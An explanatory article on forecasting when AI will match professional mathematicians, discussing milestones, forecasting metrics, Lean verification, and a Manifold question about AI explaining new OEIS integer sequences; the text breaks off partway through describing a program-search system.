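# Forecasting when AI will match professional mathematicians, and the milestones used to track it

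## What professional-level mathematics means and how a milestone makes it forecastable

Mathematicians, AI researchers and forecasters have long tried to predict when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will do mathematics as well as professional mathematicians. Nobody can check a prediction this broad, because "as well as" covers too many abilities. Forecasters therefore usually tie it to a milestone, a concrete task whose completion by an AI system marks progress towards the broader ability. Examples include winning a gold medal at a student olympiad, proving a famous conjecture (a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved), and writing a paper good enough for a leading journal. A milestone is more informative when the task draws on more of a mathematician's work and when the criteria for success are carefully written down.

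### What mathematicians do besides proving theorems

The geometer William Thurston thought that mathematicians succeed when people come to understand mathematics better, and that counting theorems does not measure this. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he criticized the outsider's view of mathematics as a supply of statements waiting for proofs. He called this the definition-theorem-proof model and objected that it does not explain where the questions come from.

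Thurston had seen the difference in his own career. As a young man he proved several dramatic theorems about foliations (roughly, ways of slicing a space into layers) and published them in a dense, conventional style. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field and telling students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He believed that plenty of good questions remained. He thought people left partly because newcomers found the papers too hard to follow. He had also assumed that people wanted answers, when they cared more about understanding the subject for themselves and needed credit for their own theorems. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he mailed explanatory notes to about 1,200 people, many of whom ran seminars on them. A list of proved theorems doesn't measure this kind of explaining, which is part of a mathematician's job.

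Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had provoked Thurston's essay, granted that he had found real weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate. But in their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they warned that a mathematician of his power should be careful about extrapolating from his own experience to other people's needs. That seems fair, since most of his colleagues need a reliable proof before they build on a result, even though Thurston could get by on informal understanding.

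The philosopher Philip Kitcher offered a more systematic inventory, which Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, take as their starting point. On Kitcher's account a mathematical practice has five parts:

- its language and concepts
- the statements it accepts
- the forms of reasoning it accepts
- the questions it regards as important
- its standards and values, such as how rigorous a proof must be

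Proving an open conjecture adds one item to the accepted statements. It may leave everything else as it was.

Definitions are an example of work that changes the other parts. Before geometers had the word "manifold", they needed a long clause about coordinates and determinants to say the same thing. Hadari and Koberda consider choosing a definition to be often a substantial contribution in its own right. Theory building has a larger effect. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) contrasts Abel's and Galois's treatments of the same problem. Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves polynomial equations of degree five or more. Galois explained which equations such formulas can solve by relating the question to the symmetries of the solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's argument, but Galois's framework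 transformed algebra. Abel's proof would have met a milestone defined only as settling the quintic, so that milestone would not have recorded Galois's later contribution.

Conjecturing and exploring are harder to define. University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that a big part of mathematics is to take a new object and "make friends with it" by playing with examples and special cases until some intuition forms.

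Mathematicians also check each other's proofs. Thurston recalled that experts came to believe Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Journals organise part of this work as refereeing, in which specialists judge whether a submission is correct and worth publishing. Referees are already short of time. According to *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026), automated submissions have so overwhelmed journals that several have stopped evaluating new manuscripts. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) also includes teaching, advising and committee service in a mathematician's work, though mathematicians tend to regard these as distractions. They take up a good deal of a career.

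Almost all the milestones test proving, and test designers are aware of this. First Proof sets AI systems research problems whose solutions are not yet public. In *First Proof Second Batch*, its organisers, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), argue that finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks matters at least as much as proving things, but say they have no concrete proposal for an experiment that would measure this ability.

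Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, points out that mathematicians cannot easily assess understanding and have for centuries accepted proof as a surrogate, which worked because people rarely had one without the other. Computers made it easier to prove a theorem without understanding it. The 1970s proof of the four colour theorem (four colours are enough for any flat map) relied on a machine to check thousands of cases, and left many mathematicians still wanting to know why the theorem is true. Williamson also invokes Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proof is therefore weaker evidence of understanding in a machine than in a person.

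### Three targets that forecasts confuse

"Professional level" can mean matching the median professional on one task, matching the best people alive on one task, or matching the whole mathematical community across its fields. To show how these differ, let h(i, t) be how well mathematician i does on task t, and let a(t) be how well the AI system does on it.

- **Median professional, one task:** a(t) is at least the median of h(i, t) over all mathematicians i.
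- **Best people, one task:** a(t) is at least the maximum of h(i, t) over all i.
- **Whole community:** a(t) is at least the maximum of h(i, t) for nearly every t that mathematicians work on.

A different person attains the maximum each time t changes, so the community as a whole is much harder to match than any one member. Litt told Epoch AI that he knows mathematicians who are far better than he is overall, yet he proves theorems that they probably could not prove in the same time. He also guessed that for some problems only about ten people understand the words in the statement. The median professional scores zero on such a problem, so outperforming the median there means almost nothing. An AI that is better than the best mathematician on that problem has outperformed about ten people.

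Broad predictions often don't keep these targets separate. Klainerman reports that in July 2026 the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at making conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman called the prediction irresponsible because solving hard problems does not establish an ability to invent concepts. Tsimerman was talking about something close to the whole-community target, and Klainerman objected that the evidence so far concerns single tasks. Both could be right about the evidence and still disagree about what it implies for future AI.

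Breadth and maturity help describe what the whole-community target demands. The terms come from a forecasting question, *Before 2028, will AI systems outperform mathematicians at suggesting reasonable explanations*, which concerns new number sequences but is meant to test whether AI will approach the "breadth and maturity of the professional mathematical community". Breadth is the range of mathematical fields and kinds of mathematical work in which a system performs well. Maturity is judgement about which questions, definitions and explanations are important, relevant and elegant.

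An AI system can be strong but lack breadth if its ability is jagged, meaning far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find similar. More tests in more fields will expose this unevenness. Maturity is harder to measure because mature mathematicians have to do the grading, and they do not always agree.

### From a vague target to a forecast

A prediction that AI will be "superhuman within a few years" cannot be scored. To make one that can, a forecaster has to choose a task, find out how well people do it, write rules for deciding the outcome, set a date and state a probability. A forecaster might, hypothetically, give a 60% chance that by the end of 2029 an AI system will find errors in submitted papers as reliably as human specialists do, though a lot can still go wrong with a forecast like this.

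The task chosen for a milestone may be easier than it looks. The organisers might plant errors in correct papers, and planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Litt told Epoch AI about similar pitfalls. Busy people who set "hard" problems tend to write ones they already know how to solve, or ones that look hard only because they are outside the setter's own field. Some unsolved problems have stayed open because hardly anyone tried them, and the best known result is what someone found on a laptop over a weekend.

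The human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same task under stated conditions. Those conditions include whether the specialists get an hour or a week, whether they may look things up, and whether they may work in pairs, and any of these choices can reverse the result. The same question can also test different abilities in people and machines. Litt explained that a person who needs an intermediate fact often has to guess that it exists and then prove it or find it, which takes reasoning. A system trained on the literature may simply recall the fact, in which case equal scores do not mean equal ability.

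Resolution criteria are the rules that decide whether the forecast event has happened, and most disputes start with them. Litt had predicted that AI would soon resolve "mildly interesting" conjectures, which he defined as ones that someone had stated in print, that at least one person really cared about, and that somebody had hopefully spent a few hours on. Even with this definition, when the interviewer raised the prediction, Litt could say only that it had arguably come true, depending on how interesting the problems were. "Autonomous" is also hard to judge. It means the AI system did the work without mathematical guidance from a person, but someone still has to decide whether choosing the problem or throwing away bad attempts counts as guidance.

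A forecasting question with tight rules may resolve YES on a technicality, while loose rules leave the decision to a judge. Once a machine has solved a problem, judges are tempted to conclude that it must have been easy. Litt suggests having mathematicians put on record beforehand which problems they think are hard.

A milestone's date interacts with its other terms. A journal can take a year or more to review a paper, so "good enough to publish by 2030" and "published by 2030" are different events. The probability a forecaster gives may also rest on little evidence. Litt answered "Primarily vibes" when asked what trend he was extrapolating for his own forecasts.

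### How to read odds, prices and medians

Litt once bet at 3-to-1 odds that AI would not reach a certain standard of research by 2030, risking $3 for every $1 he could win. If p is the probability that AI reaches the standard, his expected gain per $3 risked is (1 − p) − 3p, or 1 − 4p, which is zero at p = 25%. Litt should therefore have thought the chance was 25% or lower, and whoever accepted the bet should have thought it was 25% or higher. People read the bet as a 25% forecast, but strictly it gives only these bounds.

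A prediction market works on the same principle with many bettors. Traders buy and sell a claim that pays $1 if the answer turns out to be yes, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. This estimate is less reliable when there are few traders, when they bet play money, or when a bet ties up real money for years. The price also reflects the chance that the judge will rule yes, which may differ from the chance that AI has the ability the question was meant to track. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of reaching some ability, and the judge would say yes 70% of the time if it does and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The fair price is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.44, or 44 cents, which is 16 percentage points below the chance of the ability itself.

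A median forecast is the date by which a person or group thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. It is not a prediction that the event will happen in that year, and it does not show how widely the probability is spread over other dates. Two people can share a median of 2035 even if one gives a 5% chance of success before 2030 and the other gives 35%. Litt joked that in AI forecasting anything beyond five years "means anything from five years to never". Someone who thinks the event will probably never happen has no median date, so surveys sometimes ask people to assume it happens eventually.

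The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy once the outcome is known. It is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If two people give an event probabilities of 20% and 60% and it happens, they score (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it does not happen, they score 0.04 and 0.36. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 in either case.

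Forecasters get the best expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q. But one score is weak evidence of skill, because events that a good forecaster gives a 20% chance should still happen one time in five. Pooling scores from several mathematical milestones helps less than it would if the milestones were independent. Most of them depend on how fast the same few AI systems improve, so a forecaster who misjudges that pace will probably be wrong about all of them.

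### What a computer-checked proof settles

For some milestones, a computer can do part of the judging. People and AI systems can write proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, so that a computer can verify every step. Lean's kernel is a small program that only checks finished proofs, so bugs in the tools that help write a proof do not let a false one through. If the kernel is working correctly and accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms. Kernels can also have bugs, however. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows one, since patched, that let Lean accept a bogus proof of that theorem. For proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI-written proofs, the Lean manual recommends running several independently written kernels and comparing the proved statement with a trusted copy.

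No kernel can check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. A misformalization is a formal statement that differs from the intended conjecture, so proving it settles the wrong question. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal statement omits "greater than 2", a machine can correctly refute it in one line, because 2 is not such a sum. Such errors are usually harder to spot. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a paper can change meaning without warning.

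Confusion about which object a conjecture concerns can also invalidate a claimed result. In the mailing-list thread *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026), Antti Karttunen reported that one claimed disproof was certainly false because the AI agent had mixed up two number sequences. Misstatements seem especially likely to go unnoticed in open conjectures, since there is no known proof whose failure might reveal the error, and *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of open conjectures in Lean, includes a note about accuracy. A valid proof of an unintended statement is of no use for resolving a forecast, although Adam Marblestone observes in Asterisk that it is still useful for training an AI system.

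People still have to read the statement. In the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the reviewers work through four criteria: the statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the checkers accept the proof. Software can do most of this checking, but the reviewers relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted the statement for correctness.

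### The milestones, by how much of the work they sample

A milestone's difficulty is separate from its coverage, meaning how much of a mathematician's work it tests. A Millennium Prize Problem is about as hard as mathematics gets, but the solver doesn't have to choose the question. A paper for a top journal may be easier and still require more of what a mathematician does. The rows below are ordered from least to most coverage. This order is a judgement, and reasonable people could swap neighbouring rows.

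| Milestone | What the AI system has to do | Professional work it samples |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and benchmark scores | Solve set problems that have known answers | Applying known techniques |
| Explaining new integer sequences | State a sound rule that generates a sequence, given some of its terms | Spotting patterns, conjecturing, some judgement of elegance |
| Unpublished lemmas | Prove intermediate results from mathematicians' current research | Proving and writing up to a referee's standard |
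| Open conjectures | Settle statements that nobody has settled | Proving with no known route, sometimes with a new technique |
| Millennium Prize Problems | Solve one of seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize | Proving at the greatest difficulty, perhaps building theory |
| A paper fit for the *Annals of Mathematics* | Produce work that a top journal would publish, and do so repeatedly | Finding a worthwhile result, proving it, explaining it, satisfying referees |

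## Explaining new integer sequences: a question set for 2028

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) is an edited public database of number sequences. It includes famous sequences such as the primes and lesser-known ones such as 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16, the maximum numbers of pieces you can cut a pancake into with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 straight cuts. A mathematician who runs into an unfamiliar sequence can search for its first few terms and learn what it is, if somebody has already recorded it.

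The forecasting question *Before 2028, will AI systems outperform mathematicians at suggesting reasonable explanations* would use the newest entries as a test. AdamK, the user who wrote it, proposed showing part of each new sequence to AI systems and to groups of mathematicians, and comparing how well they work out the rule. In this task, called sequence explanation, the solver sees only some of a sequence's terms, and perhaps a hint, and must state a mathematically sound rule that generates the sequence. Unlike most other milestones, it requires the solver to come up with a statement rather than prove one.

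### How a sequence gets into the OEIS

Neil Sloane's *"A Handbook of Integer Sequences" Fifty Years Later* (2023) traces the collection to 1964, when he was a graduate student at Cornell. He had met the sequence 1, 8, 78, 944, 13800 while studying neural networks and needed a formula for its general term. He found similar sequences in the library but not this one, so he began copying sequences onto file cards. The cards became a book of 2,372 sequences in 1973 and a website in 1996. The site had 391,710 entries by January 2026, according to Nakasho's *IntSeqBERT* (2026). It passed 400,000 that October.

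An entry gives the first terms of a sequence and a definition. Contributors then add formulas, references, programs that compute more terms, and comments on where else the numbers turn up. The definition need not be a formula. For example, one sequence is defined as the number of ways to fold a strip of n blank stamps, and nobody knows a formula for it.

Anyone who registers with OEIS can propose a sequence. According to OEIS's *Overview of the contribution process*, volunteer editors try to understand the definition, check the logic and arithmetic, and send questions to the contributor. An editor-in-chief then gives final approval. Under the standard on OEIS's *Welcome* page, a sequence should be well-defined, of general interest and ideally infinite. Sloane admits that the underlying goal of including all "interesting" sequences is vague.

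The editors turn away many sequences that have a clear rule. When Neel (2026), in *Understanding of Terminology*, asked what editors mean by an "arbitrary computation", Allan Wechsler gave the example of a sequence that starts with 7 and 3 and continues with the Fibonacci numbers plus 5. A tiny program can generate it, but Wechsler would not want it in the database unless the same numbers also arose elsewhere in mathematics. "Why 7 and not 6?" he asked. The editors also turned away the primes of the form n³ + 2n² + 37n + 73, which appear in OEIS's *Examples of what not to submit*. These decisions call for a simpler version of the judgement that AdamK wants to test.

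New sequences are plentiful. Sloane estimated 30 to 50 new submissions a day in early 2023, when the database had about 360,000 entries. From then to January 2026, it grew by an average of about 29 accepted sequences a day. The editors can hardly keep up. OEIS's *Why are my submissions taking so long to be accepted* mentions a stack of drafts that often exceeds 300.

### What AdamK asked

AdamK posted the question on Manifold, a prediction market site where users write and judge questions and bet play money on each other's. To find out whether AI will approach professional mathematicians' breadth and maturity before 2028, AdamK will create or sponsor a test in mid-2027, or defer to an outside test if it is good enough.

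The human baseline is a group of professional mathematicians who work together for several hours and can consult references. The question resolves YES if the best AI systems match or outperform such groups, although its title uses only the word "outperform".

A group of three or four people is a harder baseline to beat than a median mathematician working alone, because its members can cover several fields. But the group may still have no one who knows the area a given sequence comes from.

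AdamK added that an AI system may draw most of its answers from part of mathematics, such as combinatorics or number theory, provided mathematicians find the answers acceptably important, relevant and elegant. But AdamK will lean towards NO if a successful system seems to lack the breadth of human mathematicians "in large ways". These two rules could conflict if a system explained combinatorial sequences brilliantly but was hopeless at algebra, and AdamK would then have to decide.

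### The proposed test, round by round

In the comments AdamK sketched how a test might run:

1. The organisers show the solvers the first N terms of a sequence, possibly with a hint.
2. The solvers propose an explanation. They may use the internet.
3. The organisers compare the explanation with the true sequence. Suppose it respects the hint, reproduces the N terms on show, and gets K more right before it fails.
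4. The organisers reveal something like max(N, 2K) additional terms, and the solvers try again.
5. The solvers succeed if they eventually state a rule that generates the entire sequence. They fail if they first run out of rounds or time, for which AdamK suggested a limit such as six hours per sequence.

AI systems would follow a comparable procedure with the same time limit. AdamK also considered giving more credit to solvers who needed fewer terms.

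Revealing max(N, 2K) more terms after a failure ensures that the solvers see their mistake. An explanation that gets K extra terms right first fails at term N + K + 1, so the organisers have to reveal at least K + 1 more terms. If K is zero, N more terms are enough, and if K is 1 or more, 2K is always at least K + 1. The number of visible terms also at least doubles with each failure, so a stuck group soon has much more to work with.

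If the terms shown are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, then N = 5. Almost anyone would guess that each term is double the previous one, so the nth term is 2^(n−1) and the sixth is 32. If the sixth term is instead 31, the guess matches no terms beyond those shown, so K = 0 and the organisers reveal max(5, 0) = 5 more terms: 31, 57, 99, 163, 256.

These ten numbers open OEIS's *A000127*. Put n points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, or chord. The sequence gives the largest number of regions that the chords can cut the disc into. Somebody who thinks of this picture can derive a formula:

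- The disc starts as 1 region.
- Each chord adds one region, plus one more for every earlier chord that it crosses.
- There are C(n,2) chords, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.
- Any four of the points determine exactly one crossing, so there are C(n,4) crossings, as long as no three chords meet at the same point inside the disc.

The total for n points is 1 + C(n,2) + C(n,4). For six points this is 1 + 15 + 15 = 31, and for seven it is 1 + 21 + 35 = 57. The next three values are 99, 163 and 256, as required.

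The OEIS entry also gives the reason doubling works for so long. The number of regions equals the sum of the first five numbers in a row of Pascal's triangle, and the whole row adds up to 2^(n−1). Up to n = 5, the row has no more than five numbers, so the two sums agree. For n = 6, the row is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, and the first five numbers leave out the final 1, so they add up to 31 instead of 32.

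Besides doubling, solvers may be tempted to assume that the n points are equally spaced, which gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 30, 57, 88 (OEIS *A006533*). Six equally spaced points form a regular hexagon, whose three long diagonals all meet at the centre. The small triangle that would otherwise lie between them disappears, leaving 30 regions. Three natural rules therefore share the same first five terms, and no solver could know which one the organisers had in mind. If only one guess were allowed, solvers would be penalised for bad luck. AdamK's rounds mostly avoid this, because after a reasonable wrong guess the group loses some time but gets more terms.

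### Fitting the terms is not explaining them

Through any N terms there passes a polynomial of degree at most N − 1, and anyone can find it mechanically. For 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 the polynomial is

(n⁴ − 6n³ + 23n² − 18n + 24)/24.

This polynomial is the chord formula multiplied out. A solver who had never thought about circles could have produced it from five terms and been right about every later one. But if the organisers had meant the powers of 2, the same method would have produced the same polynomial, which would have been wrong at the sixth term.

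A polynomial can continue the sequence in any way. The expression c(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5)/120 is zero for n = 1 to 5 and equals c for n = 6, so adding it to the polynomial above leaves the first five terms unchanged and makes the sixth 31 + c. The sixth term is then 31, the chord count, when c = 0, 32 when c = 1, 30 when c = −1, and 1,000 when c = 969. All of these polynomials fit the given terms perfectly, so the fit provides no evidence about what comes next.

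Asking for later terms exposes most of these answers, but not the quartic found by luck, because that polynomial generates the whole sequence. A mathematician would also want to know why the formula works. The argument about chords and crossings explains where each part of it comes from. It also implies that the count will fall when three chords meet at a point, which nobody could work out from the coefficients.

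Counting bits is a rough way to separate rules that capture some structure from rules that merely store the data. In *Where Induction Runs Out*, Ganeshan (2026) built a simple mechanical learner that accepts a rule only if writing it down takes fewer bits than writing out the terms. The rules here are recurrences, which compute each term from earlier ones. Under Ganeshan's code, the doubling rule takes 16 bits and listing 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 takes 37, so the learner would accept doubling. The recurrence in the OEIS entry for the chord sequence builds each term from the previous five and takes 74 bits, which is longer than the list of five terms. With ten terms, the list takes 111 bits and the recurrence is shorter. A polynomial or recurrence with as many free coefficients as there are terms is never shorter than the list, so this learner never accepts one.

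A simple rule can still be wrong, as doubling was. Ganeshan ran the learner on 20,000 OEIS sequences, using up to 30 terms of each. It found a recurrence that held to the end for 2,780 of them. For another 1,887, a recurrence fitted the early terms and then failed, and the learner had found no replacement by the thirtieth term. In case 30 terms had been too few, Ganeshan then gave the learner every term in the database for these 1,887 sequences. It found a recurrence for only 29. For 1,698, or 90%, it found none even with at least 40 terms, and the remaining 160 had too few terms to tell.

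These sequences have definitions, since editors accepted them, but they lie outside the family of recurrences that the learner could express. A person or an AI system that knows only a few kinds of rule will likewise keep finding patterns in the opening terms that later terms break, so knowing more kinds of rule helps somewhat on the test.

### What a hint is worth

AdamK suggested that the organisers might help solvers by revealing something about the sequence, such as that its terms are the orders (sizes) of a natural sequence of groups. Or they might let solvers ask questions, as long as the answers give no more than perhaps 5 to 10 bits of information in total.

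A yes/no question yields at most one bit of information on average, and it yields a full bit only when both answers are equally likely. If the chance of a yes is 10%, the average is about 0.47 bits. In the best case, 5 bits cut the number of equally plausible candidates by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, and 10 bits by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Hints can also be measured in bits. If about one sequence in a thousand consists of orders of groups, a hint that a given sequence is one of them provides about 10 bits.

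A 10-bit hint supplies at most a third to a half of even the simplest recurrences in Ganeshan's collection, which take between 20 and 35 bits to specify (Fibonacci takes 22), and a smaller share of anything more complicated. If the answer were among the 391,710 entries in the OEIS and all were equally likely, 10 bits would narrow the choice to about 383, but a new sequence has no such list to narrow.

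The hint may also help machines more than people. AdamK proposed it to make the task easier for people, who would use it to decide which part of mathematics to think about. A program that can generate millions of candidate rules would use it to filter them. Anyone running the test should therefore try it with and without hints. The questions a solver can ask also need some restrictions. In the chord example, a solver could use two yes/no questions about the sixth term to decide between 30, 31 and 32, and so get part of the answer without explaining anything.

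### Running it in 2027

Under this protocol, a solver could find a sequence's definition by pasting its terms into the OEIS. Solvers may use the internet and even search for the sequence itself. AdamK would guard against this by choosing sequences that people had not widely discussed online, but a new OEIS entry appears in the database's search results as soon as an editor-in-chief approves it, and drafts are public before that. The organisers would have to block the OEIS for everyone or collect sequences from contributors before the contributors submit them to the OEIS.

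Some sequences will also be too short. Starting from 5 visible terms, three failed rounds with K = 0 bring the total to 40. OEIS's *Suggested pre-submit checklist* asks contributors for only four terms, and the average entry in the test portion of Nakasho's data, which left out anything with fewer than ten terms, had 42.5. The organisers would therefore often need a program that computes more. No finite number of terms can confirm that a rule generates an infinite sequence, and the OEIS index has a section on different sequences that agree for a long time. A judge would have to compare the proposed rule with the official definition, and proving them equivalent may be a research problem.

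By mid-2027 AI may have helped to find many of the new sequences. In November 2025 the OEIS still banned submissions that were substantially the work of a language model. It has since relaxed the ban and now requires a human author who takes responsibility for the content. In *3 articles about AI in latest "Nature"*, Sloane (2026) proposed that any sequence submitted by AI be presumed wrong until someone certifies it. The Journal of Integer Sequences, a separate publication, has stopped taking new papers because of a flood of submissions that its editors attribute to language models, and hopes to resume in 2027. A test with many sequences found by AI would presumably favor AI, so AdamK would do well to check where each one came from.

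### What the traders objected to

One trader wanted a more concrete baseline before betting, because it was unclear how well people can infer the logic behind integer sequences. AdamK replied, "It's not clear to me either", and offered to settle the details with traders and mathematicians, but this did not resolve the objection.

People might do badly on these questions. Sloane's example is cutting a bagel. With a sharp knife you might get as far as 1, 2, 6, 13 pieces, which is probably not enough to guess the formula for n cuts, n(n² + 3n + 8)/6, especially since it fails for the first term, where there are no cuts. Sloane and two colleagues also studied the pattern made by joining every pair of boundary points on an n × 2 grid of squares. They have 100 terms for the number of regions but still no formula, even though they know what they are counting. A group given only the numbers would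 also have to guess what they count.

If groups of mathematicians could explain only 5% of new sequences, an AI system could match them by explaining 5%, which would be very weak evidence of professional-level mathematics. A pilot on 20 recent entries would take one group at most 120 hours and would answer much of this objection. The full test would need more entries. With 50 sequences and success rates near 50%, the difference between the AI and human scores has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, if the two sets of results are independent. The test could therefore report "matched" when either side was actually better. The OEIS can supply thousands of test items, as AdamK noted, but the test would also need funding to pay the mathematicians.

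Another trader bought Ṁ200 of NO (Ṁ is Manifold's play currency) and complained that "reasonable explanation" was too vague. The trader asked whether a polynomial fitted to the given terms would count, or a different sequence that shared those N terms. AdamK answered that the test could use only long or infinite sequences, accept only rules that also fit the remaining terms, and reveal more terms to distinguish between rival explanations. A system that offered only polynomials would clearly lack breadth, so it could not lead to a YES resolution.

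This rules out the trick answers but leaves the word "reasonable" undefined. An AI system could pass every check on the terms by returning a ten-line program that reproduces all the known terms of a new entry, with no indication of what the numbers mean. OEIS editors would probably call that program an arbitrary computation if somebody submitted it as a definition. They usually ask whether a rule has any motivation apart from producing its numbers, and that question would make a decent grading standard. AdamK could ask several editors to apply it without telling them which answers came from people.

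In the longest complaint, a trader said that the OEIS is a "thin slice of math" and that AdamK should mark the question as under construction and refund everyone. By September 2025, nobody had replied directly to the trader in the discussion under *Before 2028, will AI systems outperform mathematicians at suggesting reasonable explanations*, and AdamK had not changed the criteria.

The trader is right about coverage. The OEIS includes sequences from group theory, physics and chemistry as well as number theory, but only where something produces a list of whole numbers, which large parts of geometry and analysis rarely do. Not everything in the database is important, either. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes even the database's open conjectures, which other researchers have used to test AI on proofs, as "of uncertain mathematical significance". A good score would therefore be weak evidence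 of breadth across mathematics. AdamK has promised to consult mathematicians about elegance, but that doesn't change which subjects the test covers.

The same trader objected that guessing sequences is not what mathematicians do, so the test would measure professionals on a task outside their jobs. The trader preferred to test whether AI can prove conjectures, improve known bounds or win a major prize, and argued that solving the Riemann hypothesis would matter more than guessing most of the OEIS.

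This is only partly right, because mathematicians usually know where their numbers came from. Sloane knew what his 1964 sequence counted but had no formula for it, whereas AdamK's task is artificial because solvers would get the numbers without the source. Still, noticing a pattern in data and guessing a general statement is part of research, and most of the trader's alternatives would measure proving instead. AdamK's test is a narrow measure of conjecturing, but few other milestones are meant to measure it at all.

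### The price, and how little it tells

In November 2024 the market stood at 40%, with nine traders and a total volume of Ṁ2,834. By June 2026 it was at 36%, with 12 traders and a volume of about 6,000, according to Manifold's *Markets by AdamK*. By comparison, AdamK's market on OpenAI's Superalignment project drew 163 traders.

Three more people had traded in about 19 months. The sceptic's Ṁ200 purchase made up 7% of the volume in the November 2024 figures. With so little money and attention, it would be a mistake to read anything into the four-point fall. The price could have stayed at 36% because traders judged the recent progress irrelevant to the question, or because nobody was looking. The price does show that the few people who bet did not think the outcome was obvious.

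The price also reflects how traders expect AdamK to resolve the question. AdamK can choose the test, adjust the criteria and decide what counts as breadth. AdamK promised to try to avoid a YES if AI clearly lacks the breadth and maturity of the profession, and to be conservative about accepting one, but made no matching promise to avoid a NO if AI has them. Suppose traders expect AdamK to accept a winning AI score only half the time, because of doubts about breadth or elegance, and never to say YES without one. A price of 36% would then imply a 72% chance that AI matches the mathematicians on the sequences themselves.

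## How well machines find the rule behind a sequence

Nobody has run AdamK's test yet, so forecasters have to judge the 2028 question from tests that researchers built for other purposes. Those tests involve four tasks that are easy to confuse. For the triangular numbers, which count the dots in a growing triangle, they would be:

| Task | What the solver gets | What the solver must return |
|---|---|---|
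| Predict the next term | 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 | 15 |
| Find a program | 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 | Any program that outputs these terms |
| Write code from a definition | "The sum of the whole numbers up to n" | A program that computes the nth term |
| State the rule in words | 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 | "Add up the whole numbers from 0 to n" |

Stating the rule in words is most like what AdamK's solvers would do. Writing code from a definition is least like it, because the solver is given the rule.

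### Predicting the next term

A solver can guess the next term without knowing the rule, or can get it wrong with a rule that fits every term shown, as doubling does for the chord sequence. In another example, from *FACT* (Belcak, Schenker and colleagues, 2022), 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 could continue with 8, the next Fibonacci number, or with 9. The same five terms are the numbers of alkanes (the simplest hydrocarbons) with two to six carbon atoms, and there are nine alkanes with seven.

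Belcak and colleagues assembled more than 3.6 million sequences. About 341,000 came from the OEIS, and a computer generated the rest from random formulas of increasing length. They set five tasks, which they ranked from easiest to hardest:

1. Say what type of sequence it is, such as periodic or bounded.
2. Group similar sequences together.
3. Decide whether one run of terms continues another.
4. Predict the next term.
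5. Fill in terms missing from anywhere in the sequence.

Researchers trained small neural networks and standard statistical models only on generated sequences, then tested them on both generated sequences and ones from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). One task was to decide whether one run of terms continues another. The best network was right 98% of the time on generated sequences and 87% on OEIS ones, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Another task was to predict the next term, with error measured on a logarithmic scale so that near misses counted as smaller errors. The best network's error on OEIS sequences was 0.58, against 0.92 for a baseline that ignores the terms.

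Nakasho set a stricter standard in 2026 by counting only exact answers. He hid some of the terms in about 220,000 OEIS sequences and trained a network, IntSeqBERT, to fill them in from the rest. The network estimates a missing term's size and its remainder when divided by each number from 2 to 101, and a separate program looks for a whole number that fits these estimates. For example, if a term lies between 100 and 200 and leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7, it must be 142. Changing the last remainder to 3 would make it 157, so a small error in one remainder can produce a wrong answer.

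Nakasho tested IntSeqBERT on 10,000 sequences kept out of training. Given all the earlier terms, it predicted the final one exactly 19% of the time. A plain Transformer, the type of network behind language models, was right 2.6% of the time, partly because Nakasho's version could not output numbers of 20,000 or more. IntSeqBERT's success rate was 68% for terms below 100, 21% for terms between 100 and 100,000, and close to zero for larger ones. In 96% of cases, though, it estimated the size of a hidden term to within a factor of about three. It had apparently learned how fast sequences tend to grow, but much less about their rules. Nakasho trained it on a single consumer graphics card, so these scores are poor evidence about today's much larger models.

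### Finding a program from the terms

Thibault Gauthier and Josef Urban, at the Czech Technical University in Prague, have a system that searches for programs without any human-written examples to learn from. As Gauthier and Urban (2025), in *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch*, describe it, the system improves by training on its own successes:

1. The system writes random programs in a tiny language with the numbers 0, 1 and 2, two variables, basic arithmetic, an if-then operation and three kinds of loop.
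2. It runs the programs and compares their output with the sequences in the OEIS.
3. For each sequence that it has matched, it keeps the shortest and the fastest program found so far.
4. It trains a neural network on the matched pairs, so that the network learns to translate a list of terms into a program, much as other networks translate French into English.
5. The network proposes many new programs for each sequence, and the system goes back to step 2.

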